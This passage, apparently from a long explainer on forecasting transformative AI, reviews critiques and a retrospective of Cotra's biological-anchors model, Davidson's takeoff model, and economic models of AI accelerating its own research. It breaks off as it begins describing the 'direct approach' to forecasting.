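Suppose a training run will become affordable once computation is 1,000 times cheaper, which takes about ten halvings of its price. If the price halves every 2.5 years starting in 2020, the run becomes affordable in 2045. A forecaster who thinks halving times of two, 2.5 and 3.5 years are equally likely should give 2040, 2045 and 2055 a one-third chance each, rather than use only 2045.

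Cotra gave a range of plausible medians, from 2040 to 2080, but did not build that range into her main forecast. The model's 47% probability for 2050 was therefore calculated as if her trend lines were certain. Barnett's objection is correct, and a modeller could meet it by giving each trend its own probability distribution.

The correction would not necessarily make the forecast later because, as a commenter pointed out, extra uncertainty also raises the probability of very early dates, including those before 2030. Barnett expected a later result for a separate reason, which was that he thought hardware would improve more slowly.

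Yudkowsky had criticized a similar confusion in his essay, where a character named Humbali insists that anyone unsure of an early date should move their forecast towards 2050. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. It implies about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next 1,000 years, even though it looks modest because it spreads its probability extremely widely.

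Before 2020, Barnett thought advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and Cotra's model did not narrow that range much for him. He still considered her report the most useful on the subject, because others could replace its inputs with their own.

### Should the anchors be averaged?

In a 2022 review, David Roodman questioned Cotra's choice to combine the anchors by taking a weighted average of their distributions. The alternative is to ask which anchor gives the method that works with the least compute, since developers need only one working method.

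An invented example with two anchors shows the difference. Suppose a project can afford 10^30 FLOP. Anchor A gives a 60% chance that this is enough, and anchor B gives 20%. With equal weights, the average is 40%, which is right if exactly one anchor is correct and each is equally likely to be.

Suppose the anchors describe two routes that developers could try, with a 60% chance that route A works and a 20% chance that route B does. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, so the chance that at least one works is 68%. If route B works only in cases where route A also works, the chance that at least one works is 60%. It doesn't fall to 40%, the average of the two, in either case, because adding a less promising route cannot make the first one less likely to work.

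Cotra's weights answer much of this objection, because they refer to the *smallest* sufficient amount of compute and so are already meant to account for approaches that need less. Suppose one anchor requires exactly 10^30 FLOP and another 10^36. If she thinks the smaller amount has a 50% chance of being enough and the larger amount 90%, she gives the first anchor a weight of 50% and the second the additional 40%, and leaves 10% for neither. A project with 10^30 FLOP then has a 50% chance of success, which matches her estimate.

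The method is less exact when each anchor covers a wide range. For instance, the medium-horizon distribution includes some requirements below the short-horizon median, and the short-horizon distribution includes some above the medium-horizon median. An anchor that usually gives the lower requirement can therefore give the higher one, and averaging the distributions does not select the lower requirement in each case. To the extent that the anchors are separate routes, this makes Cotra's dates somewhat too late. The size of the error depends on how closely the routes' chances of success are linked. The routes probably share many obstacles, since most rely on training a large network with similar methods.

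### How much computation did evolution really do?

Since natural selection acted on whole organisms and their surroundings, replaying it might take far more than the 10^41 FLOP that Cotra counted in nervous systems. Thermodynamics gives a rough limit on how much computation nature itself could have done. At around body temperature, Landauer's principle allows about 3 × 10^20 irreversible operations per joule. The Earth absorbs roughly 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, which over the 10^16 seconds in Cotra's calculation comes to about 10^33 joules:

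1.2 × 10^33 joules × 3 × 10^20 operations per joule ≈ 4 × 10^53 operations

Nearly all of that energy warmed land, air and water, so the computation that mattered to evolution must have been much smaller than the limit. The limit is still more than a trillion times Cotra's count. It also does not cap the computation a simulation would need, since a computer that tracked every atom could need more operations than nature did.

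Even for 2100, a figure near this limit would lower Cotra's 78% probability of transformative AI by only about five percentage points, because the evolution anchor has a weight of 10% and gives about even odds by then.

A higher estimate for evolution would matter more to someone who used evolution as an upper limit on the compute required and knew nothing else. Spreading probability evenly over the 18 orders of magnitude between 10^23 and 10^41 FLOP gives a one-in-three chance that the requirement lies within the first six. Extending the range to 10^53 lowers that chance to one in five. Few forecasters know so little, because they have also learned something about the requirement from experience with neural networks.

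Yudkowsky argued that all estimates of evolution's computation were irrelevant because AI researchers use computation so differently. Karnofsky agreed that the number made a poor median estimate, but he thought people could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution had. If he is right, a larger estimate would raise the upper limit on the computation needed without making it more likely that developers would need that much.

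## How well has the biological-anchors forecast held up?

Nobody has trained a transformative model, so nobody can check how much compute one requires. Cotra's projections of what developers could afford are easier to judge, because we now have several years of data. In 2025, John Crox compared the similar projections in Davidson's later model with measured trends. Scott Alexander drew on that comparison in his February 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective and concluded that Cotra had most inputs nearly right and one badly wrong.

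### Spending, prices and the size of training runs

Cotra expected the largest training run to cost about $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million a year later and $1 billion by 2025. The runs with public estimates cost less. GPT-3 cost roughly $4.6 million in 2020, GPT-4 about $50 million in 2022, and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, about $400 million. Companies may have paid for bigger runs without announcing them, but her figure for 2025 was probably about twice the actual cost.

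However, her model forecasts when companies could afford a training run, and they could have afforded a $1 billion one. GPT-4.5's training used only about 6% of the $7 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

Her price forecast erred in the other direction. In 2020 she expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. Two years later she raised that to 3.8 × 10^18, almost ten times as much. Hadshar quotes a passage explaining that this was partly because she had used the ordinary rental price of a V100 chip, while big companies paid two to three times less.

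The two errors partly offset each other, and Cotra's forecast of physical compute was very good for the first five years. A billion dollars at her original price would have bought 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 that year, used about 5 × 10^26, according to Epoch AI. Starting from about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, her figure implies that the largest run would grow a little more than fivefold each year. The measured rate is also about fivefold, with a range of four to six.

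Cotra assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, or grow by a factor of 1.4 a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) reports that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. If spending started at $400 million in 2025 and grew at that rate, it would overtake Cotra's projection within about a year.

The price of computation has also fallen faster than she assumed. She expected it to halve every 2.5 years, which Barnett thought too optimistic, but the performance a dollar buys has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. Most of this gain came in one jump, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips after a nearly flat period that lasted until mid-2024. Three years with one such jump are a poor test of an assumption about the next fifty, so Barnett could still be right about the long run.

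Alexander adds that Cotra and Davidson ignored the growing length of training runs. Length matters a great deal in a forecast that starts from the number of chips a company owns, since the same chips perform twice as many operations in six months as in three. It matters less in Cotra's model, which starts from the cost of one run, because renting chips for twice as long costs twice as much and her spending figure therefore already allows for longer runs. The measured trends fit this reading. Costs grow 3.5 times a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49 times, which together imply that training compute grows 5.2 times a year and leave almost nothing for length to explain.

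The size of the largest training run has also become a less reliable guide to how capable the best model is. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on extending the later stages of training for a smaller model. Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse this.

### The largest miss

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured figure is about three times. Over the five years to 2025, the assumed rate compounds to a gain of about 3.7-fold and the measured rate to 243-fold.

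Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six open-source image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the best system of 2012. They found that the computation needed halved every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of 1.7 times a year, and Cotra assumed a slower rate than that.

Her adjustment was the smaller part of the error. At the study's rate, algorithms would have become 13.5 times as efficient in five years. Her slower rate reduced that gain by a factor of 3.6, while the study's estimate and the newer measurement differ by a factor of 18.

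Hernandez and Brown also reported that the time needed to solve a standard set of linear-programming problems, which involve finding the best plan under many constraints, had halved every 13 months for two decades. An older review by Katja Grace covered six fields, and Christiano summarised its results as halvings every 13 to 36 months. A threefold gain each year means a halving in less than eight months, so even the fastest rate available to Cotra, used without adjustment, would have been much too slow.

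Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found most of the ways to match AlexNet's 2012 performance with less compute, but had many left to find for harder tasks. He cites later research in which the apparent rate of progress varies by a factor of ten with the difficulty of the task. Difficulty is probably not the whole explanation, because the estimate depended heavily on the method even for image classifiers. When Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu studied image recognition again in 2022, they found that the compute required halved every nine months.

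### How certain is the newer figure?

The threefold estimate comes from comparing older and newer language models, but there are few models to compare, and their developers tested them in different ways. The newer models also learned from better data, and the method cannot separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms.

Algorithmic progress is also hard to summarize with a single yearly multiplier because an algorithm can be better at one scale and worse at another. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, outperforms older designs in large training runs but does worse in small ones, so the efficiency gain from switching to it depends on how much compute the developer has. Other improvements, such as careful tuning of a model's training settings, may help that model but not its successor.

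Reasoning models add to the uncertainty. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that these models were as large an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. In a later article listed by Epoch AI, Ho described algorithmic progress as the least understood driver of AI progress.

Crox used a rate of 1.5 times a year in his most conservative scenario, to allow for the criticisms of the threefold estimate. He also suggested that reasoning models might have raised the rate to ten times a year. The table shows how long it would take to gain eight orders of magnitude of effective compute at rates across that range. In the middle column, physical compute keeps growing fivefold a year. In the last column, companies stop raising their budgets, so physical compute grows only as chips get cheaper, at 1.49 times a year.

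| Yearly gain from algorithms | Years needed if physical compute grows fivefold | Years needed if budgets stay flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 | 23 |
| 3 times | 7 | 12 |
| 10 times | 5 | 7 |

While budgets are growing this fast, the disagreement over algorithms changes the forecast date by only a few years. It matters much more once companies can no longer multiply their spending, which Crox expected to happen around 2030.

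### What faster progress does to the date

The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude less than the 10^31 FLOP median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor. Starting from 2020, effective compute would reach that median in about 2040 if it grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, about 2034 at a factor of 3.6, and about 2028 at a factor of 10.7.

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 3.6 times a year and that the real figure was 10.7. The 3.6 looks like a slip, because his retrospective gives the same number for the measured growth of physical compute alone, which a threefold gain from algorithms raises to about 10.7. For the years after 2025, Cotra assumed yearly growth of 1.4 times from spending, 1.3 from cheaper chips and 1.3 or a little more from algorithms, which multiply to about 2.5. Crox also gives 2.5 for Davidson's original model. Both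 forecasters were therefore further from the measured rate than Alexander suggests, although Cotra projected much faster growth before 2025 because she included the jump to a $1 billion training run.

Multiplying Grok 4's compute by a 243-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency gives the equivalent of about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 software. In Cotra's model, the best-funded project would reach that level in 2030. On these figures, developers were about five years ahead of her forecast by 2025, and almost all of the lead came from better algorithms.

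Astral Codex Ten argues that correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to today's. That is true only if one also removes her limits on total algorithmic progress. For the medium-horizon anchor, which had the largest weight, she assumed that better algorithms could cut the compute needed for training by at most a factor of a thousand, from 3 × 10^34 FLOP to 3 × 10^31. Algorithms would reach that limit in about 2040 at her original rate, or in 2026 if their efficiency triples every year. In both cases a developer must still pay for 3 × 10^31 FLOP, which her projections of budgets and chip prices make possible only in the mid-2040s.

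Without the ceiling on algorithmic improvement, the same anchor's median comes within reach in the early 2030s. The ceiling therefore mattered as much as the assumed rate of improvement, but it has attracted much less attention. For the short-horizon anchor, she capped the gain at a hundredfold, which a threefold annual improvement would have reached by early 2024.

### Rerunning Davidson's model

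Davidson extended Cotra's approach by adding the effect of AI on AI research. With his original settings, the model predicted AI able to do all the work in the economy in about 2040. With newer figures, Crox got 2030, which Alexander takes as a sign that a corrected version of the method agrees with current opinion.

Crox first raised the annual growth in effective compute from a factor of 2.5 to about 12, based on measured trends, which moved the date to late 2034. He then lowered the compute required from 10^36 FLOP with 2022 software to 2 × 10^32, a change that did not come from measured trends. The second change alone would have moved the date to 2032, and the two together gave late 2028. His final average of 2030 comes from several scenarios, most of which also assume that growth will slow as training runs become too expensive.

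The lower requirement depends on several estimates. Crox judged that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and put their effective training compute at about 10^27 FLOP. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Going from 2.5% to 100% would take a little over five, which gives a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

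Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to support with data and that anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. His conservative scenario starts from 1% and assumes a gap of eight orders of magnitude, which raises the requirement to 10^35. It also assumes slower growth in compute, and it puts full automation in 2035. His aggressive scenario put full automation at the end of 2026, and events have nearly ruled that out.

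About half of the shift from 2040 to 2030 therefore comes from a new guess about the compute required, the quantity Cotra's anchors were meant to estimate. The measured inputs alone support a date in the mid-2030s.

### Did other forecasters do better?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked some of the same questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October. Of the 169 participants, 80 were *superforecasters*, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were experts on subjects related to existential risk. Hadshar matched three of the questions to inputs in Cotra's model. The table compares the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's 2020 assumptions.

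| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | About $400 million (GPT-4.5) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2 years at first | 8.4 years | About 7 months |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | About 4 × 10^18 by 2023 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years since 2023 |
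| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 8 months |

The superforecasters did far worse on spending, even though they made their forecasts two years later and for a nearer date. GPT-4's training had probably already cost more than their median for the end of 2024. Even their 95th-percentile answer was typically only $70 million, and their median for 2030 was about $100 million, a quarter of what GPT-4.5 cost. Their error is partly excusable because OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT or disclosed anything about GPT-4, but Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing.

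They forecast algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra did, but still predicted less than half the measured pace. They were asked only about matching AlexNet, the same easy target that had misled her.

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 3% chance that a transformative training run is affordable by 2030 and a 20% chance by 2050, compared with 8% and 46% with her own inputs. The median moves to about 2090. Most of the difference arises because the superforecasters expected spending to grow more slowly and chip prices to fall more slowly than Cotra did. On both, the data so far are closer to her forecasts. The superforecasters, despite their excellent general records, therefore improved little on one analyst who had studied the subject closely, and they were much further off on the largest input.

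### Cotra's own revisions

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten notes that she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. She attributed most of the change to further thought and conversation, and little of it to events. In his retrospective, Alexander supposed that her estimate had since become even earlier.

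The commenter found this suspicious. If thinking and talking had shifted Cotra's view in the same direction as the views of people around her, social pressure might also have shaped her original date. In that case, a better figure for algorithms would have made no difference, because she would have adjusted some other input until the result looked reasonable again. The commenter did not accuse her of trying to deceive anyone.

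Alexander replied that he had looked into this and come to believe it less. Cotra had almost no other studies of algorithmic progress to choose from, and most of her other inputs turned out well. The commenter answered that the 2022 revision proves she had other ways to reach an earlier date. The revision does show that the model was flexible, but it is weak evidence about her motives. Cotra volunteered that algorithmic progress was the input she had studied least and invited readers to change it, which someone who wanted a comfortable answer would have had little reason to do.

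### Who was right?

Alexander concludes that Cotra built a good model but spoiled it with one bad estimate. He credits her with predicting that AI would keep improving smoothly as effective compute grew. Yudkowsky has called his own 2021 critique "clearly correct in retrospect". He blames Open Philanthropy more than Cotra because it sponsored and promoted the forecast.

Some of Yudkowsky's claims have held up better than others. He expected dates near 2050 to prove too late, and most forecasters who follow the field closely now agree. He also expected a new method to make Cotra's trend lines useless, which has not happened. Reasoning models changed how developers use computation, but Alexander doubts that they amount to the kind of break Yudkowsky described. Alexander still credits the structure of Yudkowsky's argument, which was that AI would arrive early either because deep learning paid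 off quickly or because researchers found something better in the meantime. Yudkowsky can get only modest credit, since he gave no year or probabilities.

Yudkowsky's complaint that the model can produce almost any date has better support. Daniel Kokotajlo recalled changing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to values he found more plausible and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people don't admit that the intuition comes first, if the same method can yield 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. Kokotajlo's main disagreement with Cotra was over how much compute is required, which no measurement has settled since.

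Some criticisms of the model's details have also held up. Nostalgebraist said that the result depended on lightly researched inputs, including algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, like Barnett, objected to giving such inputs single values instead of ranges. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving by the median date in a typical forecast today. That probability would have been higher if the model had used a range for algorithmic progress that included a threefold yearly gain.

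The 2050 date could still be right. Astral Codex Ten calls it implausible because current forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, but those forecasts could also be wrong. If transformative AI arrives in 2050, Cotra's median will have been correct despite the error in her inputs, and transformative AI will have required more compute than she thought.

The anchors themselves take longer to test. Each one becomes less credible if developers pass its requirement without producing transformative AI. Developers have passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 FLOP if the threefold estimate of algorithmic progress is right, but not if Cotra's slower rate is. The threefold estimate therefore makes her forecast dates earlier, but it also counts against the lifetime anchor, which requires the least compute.

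Alexander thinks experience has also ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can do tasks that take people seconds and is completing tasks that take hours. But the effective horizon can be much shorter than the task, as it was for OpenAI's Dota program. Success at short tasks therefore does not refute the anchor, because a model that learned from short examples might still do long tasks. The anchor's median is 10^31 FLOP, about a hundred times the effective compute of 2025. If physical compute keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithms threefold, developers will reach that level in about 2027.

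## How do forecasts change if AI speeds up its own development?

In Cotra's model, chip prices and algorithms improve along curves that she set in advance, so AI that could do half of a researcher's work would not make the next AI arrive any sooner. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, replaced those curves with a model of the research behind the improvements and let AI do a growing share of it. His median date for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks is 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for Cotra's model, although he based the compute requirement on her anchors.

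He also forecast the length of the *takeoff*, which he measured from when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. He estimated that AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion if people used it wherever it was profitable.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's model starts with the compute needed to train AGI. He assumed that AGI would take ten times as much as Cotra's transformative model, and his median estimate was about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

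Davidson then estimated how much less training compute would be enough for AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess was 10,000 times less, or 10^32 FLOP, but he thought any factor from ten to 100 million was plausible. The evidence for this gap is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. Brain size suggests a smaller gap. Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about five more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger might add about 120 points, if one extrapolates "heroically". A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be a factor of about 100.

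*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues that comparisons of this kind give only a lower limit on the gap. AI passed the whole human range in some fields before it entered that range in others, so its abilities are much more uneven than those of people with different IQs. The reviewer thought Davidson should have used the largest of his lower limits instead of roughly their average. A wider gap would make the takeoff slower.

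As in Cotra's model, developers cross the gap through higher spending, cheaper chips and better software. Davidson expected investment to jump once AI could automate about 6% of tasks, because companies and governments would then see its value. From historical data, he estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings in the FLOP a dollar buys. Each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings in the efficiency of algorithms. In a simple version of the model with no help from AI, the largest training run crosses the gap in about eight years. A more careful version with additional bottlenecks takes about 12 years.

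Finally, AI starts to do some of the research. If it takes over half the tasks, researchers can put twice as much time into each remaining task, which doubles total output as long as AI keeps up on its half. Companies can also run many more AI workers than they had people, which raises output further until the human half becomes the limit. Davidson's best guess was that automating 20% of the tasks would speed up research by 1.2 to two times, automating half by two to eight times, and automating 75% by four to 60 times. In the model, AI also raises GDP, which increases the money available for training runs. Together, these effects shorten the takeoff from 12 years to about five.

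Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he thought plausible. Among the runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. A tenth lasted less than ten months and a tenth more than 12 years. The median is shorter than five years partly because a low compute requirement for AGI rules out a wide gap.

For a requirement of 10^36 FLOP, help from earlier AI brings the date forward by about six years, and faster growth in spending brings it forward by about two. A wider gap also brings the date forward, even though it makes the takeoff longer, because AI that can help with research arrives sooner. The compute requirement affects the date more than any of these factors. When Davidson lowered the median requirement to about 10^31 FLOP, the level of Cotra's short-horizon anchor, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034.

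The model leaves out data and any delay between building an AI and using it, and Davidson called his investment assumptions "hacky". After allowing for delays and sudden jumps in ability, he kept a median takeoff of three years but widened the range, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. The reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next decade, which would have been a useful check on a model with so many assumptions.

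Davidson also expected AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything to arrive less than a year after AGI, because AI would by then be doing the software research. For that to happen, those AI systems would have to find improvements faster than the remaining ones became harder to find.

### Diminishing returns

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard equation for research with diminishing returns, which can be written as:

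growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find once researchers have found the easy ones.

Dividing λ by β gives r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Davidson's figure of 1.25 is an estimate of r. While people do the research, r determines how much progress a growing workforce produces. Once AI does all the research, as in Karnofsky's PASTA, each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run.

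Suppose the number of chips stays fixed, researchers never duplicate work, and software efficiency first doubles in 12 months. If r is 0.7, each further doubling needs 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7, times as much research as the one before. The workforce has only doubled, so the second doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the first, or about 16 months. If r is 1.3, the second doubling needs only 1.7 times as much research, so it takes 0.85 times as long, or about 10 months.

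| Doubling of software efficiency | Time taken if r = 0.7 | Time taken if r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16 months | 10 months |
| Third | 22 months | 9 months |
| Fourth | 29 months | 7 months |
| Fifth | 39 months | 6 months |

Five doublings make software 32 times as efficient. They take almost ten years if r is 0.7, five years (one per doubling) if r is exactly 1, and less than four years if r is 1.3. If r stayed at 1.3, the formula would give an infinite number of doublings in less than seven years, so r would have to fall at some point in any real laboratory.

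Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest rate they list, the same calculation would give about 2.1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate r at between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Citing those estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that, with no other bottleneck, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. The published estimates therefore lean towards acceleration, but they are too uncertain to rule out a value below 1.

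*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI while some research tasks still need people: each chip does more research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. In its model, research tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of work on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another. Efficiency gains therefore help less and less unless AI also becomes able to do the tasks that need people.

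### Do experiments hold research back?

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If each idea takes one chip one month to test, a laboratory with 1,000 chips can test 1,000 ideas a month, whether it has a thousand researchers or a million. Software that multiplied the number of AI researchers would then soon stop helping. But a larger workforce could still speed up progress if it chose experiments more carefully or learned as much from smaller ones.

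Economists describe these possibilities with the *elasticity of substitution*. It is zero in the example with 1,000 chips, where the proportions are fixed. A value above 1 means extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated a value of about 2.6 from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, which suggests that compute and employees are good substitutes.

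Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. The price of a FLOP fell, but the models grew so much that the price of such an experiment rose faster than salaries. This version gave an elasticity of −0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is right, software alone could not produce an explosion unless improvements became easier to find as algorithms got better. In that case, even a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu considered fairly implausible.

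The data are too weak to settle the question. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but if the ratio changed over time, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate could be badly wrong.

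Researchers already use scaling laws to learn from small experiments, and AI might find better ways to do this. But small experiments can miss the value of an algorithm that, like the transformer, works best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training compute grows with them. In that case, a company that stopped adding chips would eventually stop improving, however many artificial researchers it had. Training time is another limit, since a single run can last three months or more.

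The compute bottleneck is a strong objection to an explosion driven by software alone, but a weaker one to an earlier date for transformative AI, because companies keep adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year.

### When AI pays for more chips

More capable AI can also bring in revenue that developers spend on more chips to train still better AI. Davidson linked spending on training runs to GDP, but investment in his model starts rising rapidly at a point he chose in advance. In Epoch AI's GATE model of the whole economy, published in 2025, investment responds to the returns from automation. GATE combines a compute-based account of AI development with models of automation and economic growth. Adjustment costs in the model make it expensive to build up capital very quickly. Users can change the inputs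 to compare scenarios.

In the version of Cunningham and colleagues' model that includes an economy, the strengths of the feedback loops add up, and progress accelerates without outside help if the total is above 1. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade by itself, but a second loop, through revenue and chips, with a strength of 0.4 would bring the total to 1.1, and progress would accelerate.

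The second loop already operates inside the AI industry, where companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, though investors still finance most of their spending. The loop is hard to detect in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This loop is also slower than the software loop because it requires building data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

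### Is AI already accelerating AI progress?

Cunningham and colleagues used their model to estimate whether the software loop was strong enough in 2026 to sustain an acceleration. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, raising the score by one point takes about 15% more effective compute. If r is 1, making algorithms 15% more efficient takes about 15% more research effort. In that case, each one-point gain must raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to keep accelerating progress.

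They estimated that the actual gain was about 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is equivalent to 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

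This calculation is rough. Employees judged their own productivity, so the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. Even a true fourfold gain would speed up research by less than that if research also depends on chips. Both problems suggest that the real figure is below 9%. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one used to count the points.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If r is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, each point needs to add only about 8%, so the 9% estimate would be enough. The gain per point has also probably been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the latest models' contribution. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

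Anthropic likewise reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, agree that the gains have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

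AI companies' own figures show a steep rise in their researchers' use of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart discussed by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher spending about $600 a day on such agents by late August, up from almost nothing in February. Code and spending are inputs to research and can grow much faster than discoveries do, though companies would hardly spend this much if the agents were useless.

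METR tested the agents' contribution more directly with a contest in which programmers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that each 1% gain took people roughly 16 hours of work. METR then gave six AI models the highly optimised program from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. METR published the test in July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the result may already be out of date.

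One explanation is that agents make the easy improvements and then get stuck. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps people pick apples, starting with the low-hanging fruit. Progress could also stall if AI improves only some parts of the work. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it makes that stage free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect that AI could cause temporary spurts of progress that look like the start of an explosion.

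Forecasts of how far AI will speed up its own development differ widely. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because a system could build its successor and still run into diminishing returns or a shortage of chips.

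AI's help with research can bring the date forward even if the feedback loop never becomes self-sustaining. In Davidson's model, partial automation of research shortens the time until full automation by several years. Forecasters who extrapolate recent trends risk counting this effect twice, though, because measured progress already includes the help AI has given so far. A further correction is justified only if AI's contribution keeps growing faster than research gets harder.

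## Can the date be read from what AI systems already do?

Davidson's dates still depend on comparisons with brains. Other forecasters start from how well existing models perform and estimate when the trend will reach a chosen level. They need a measure that changes steadily and a threshold that would show AI could do a scientist's or a programmer's job.

### The direct approach

Language models learn by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Developers score the predictions by their *loss*, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the token that really came next. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as training compute grows. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed using these laws to estimate how much compute would let a model imitate a person so well that a trained expert could not tell them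 apart over a long stretch of work. Epoch AI calls this the direct approach, because it relies on the model's own performance rather than on a stand-in such as the brain. It has four steps:

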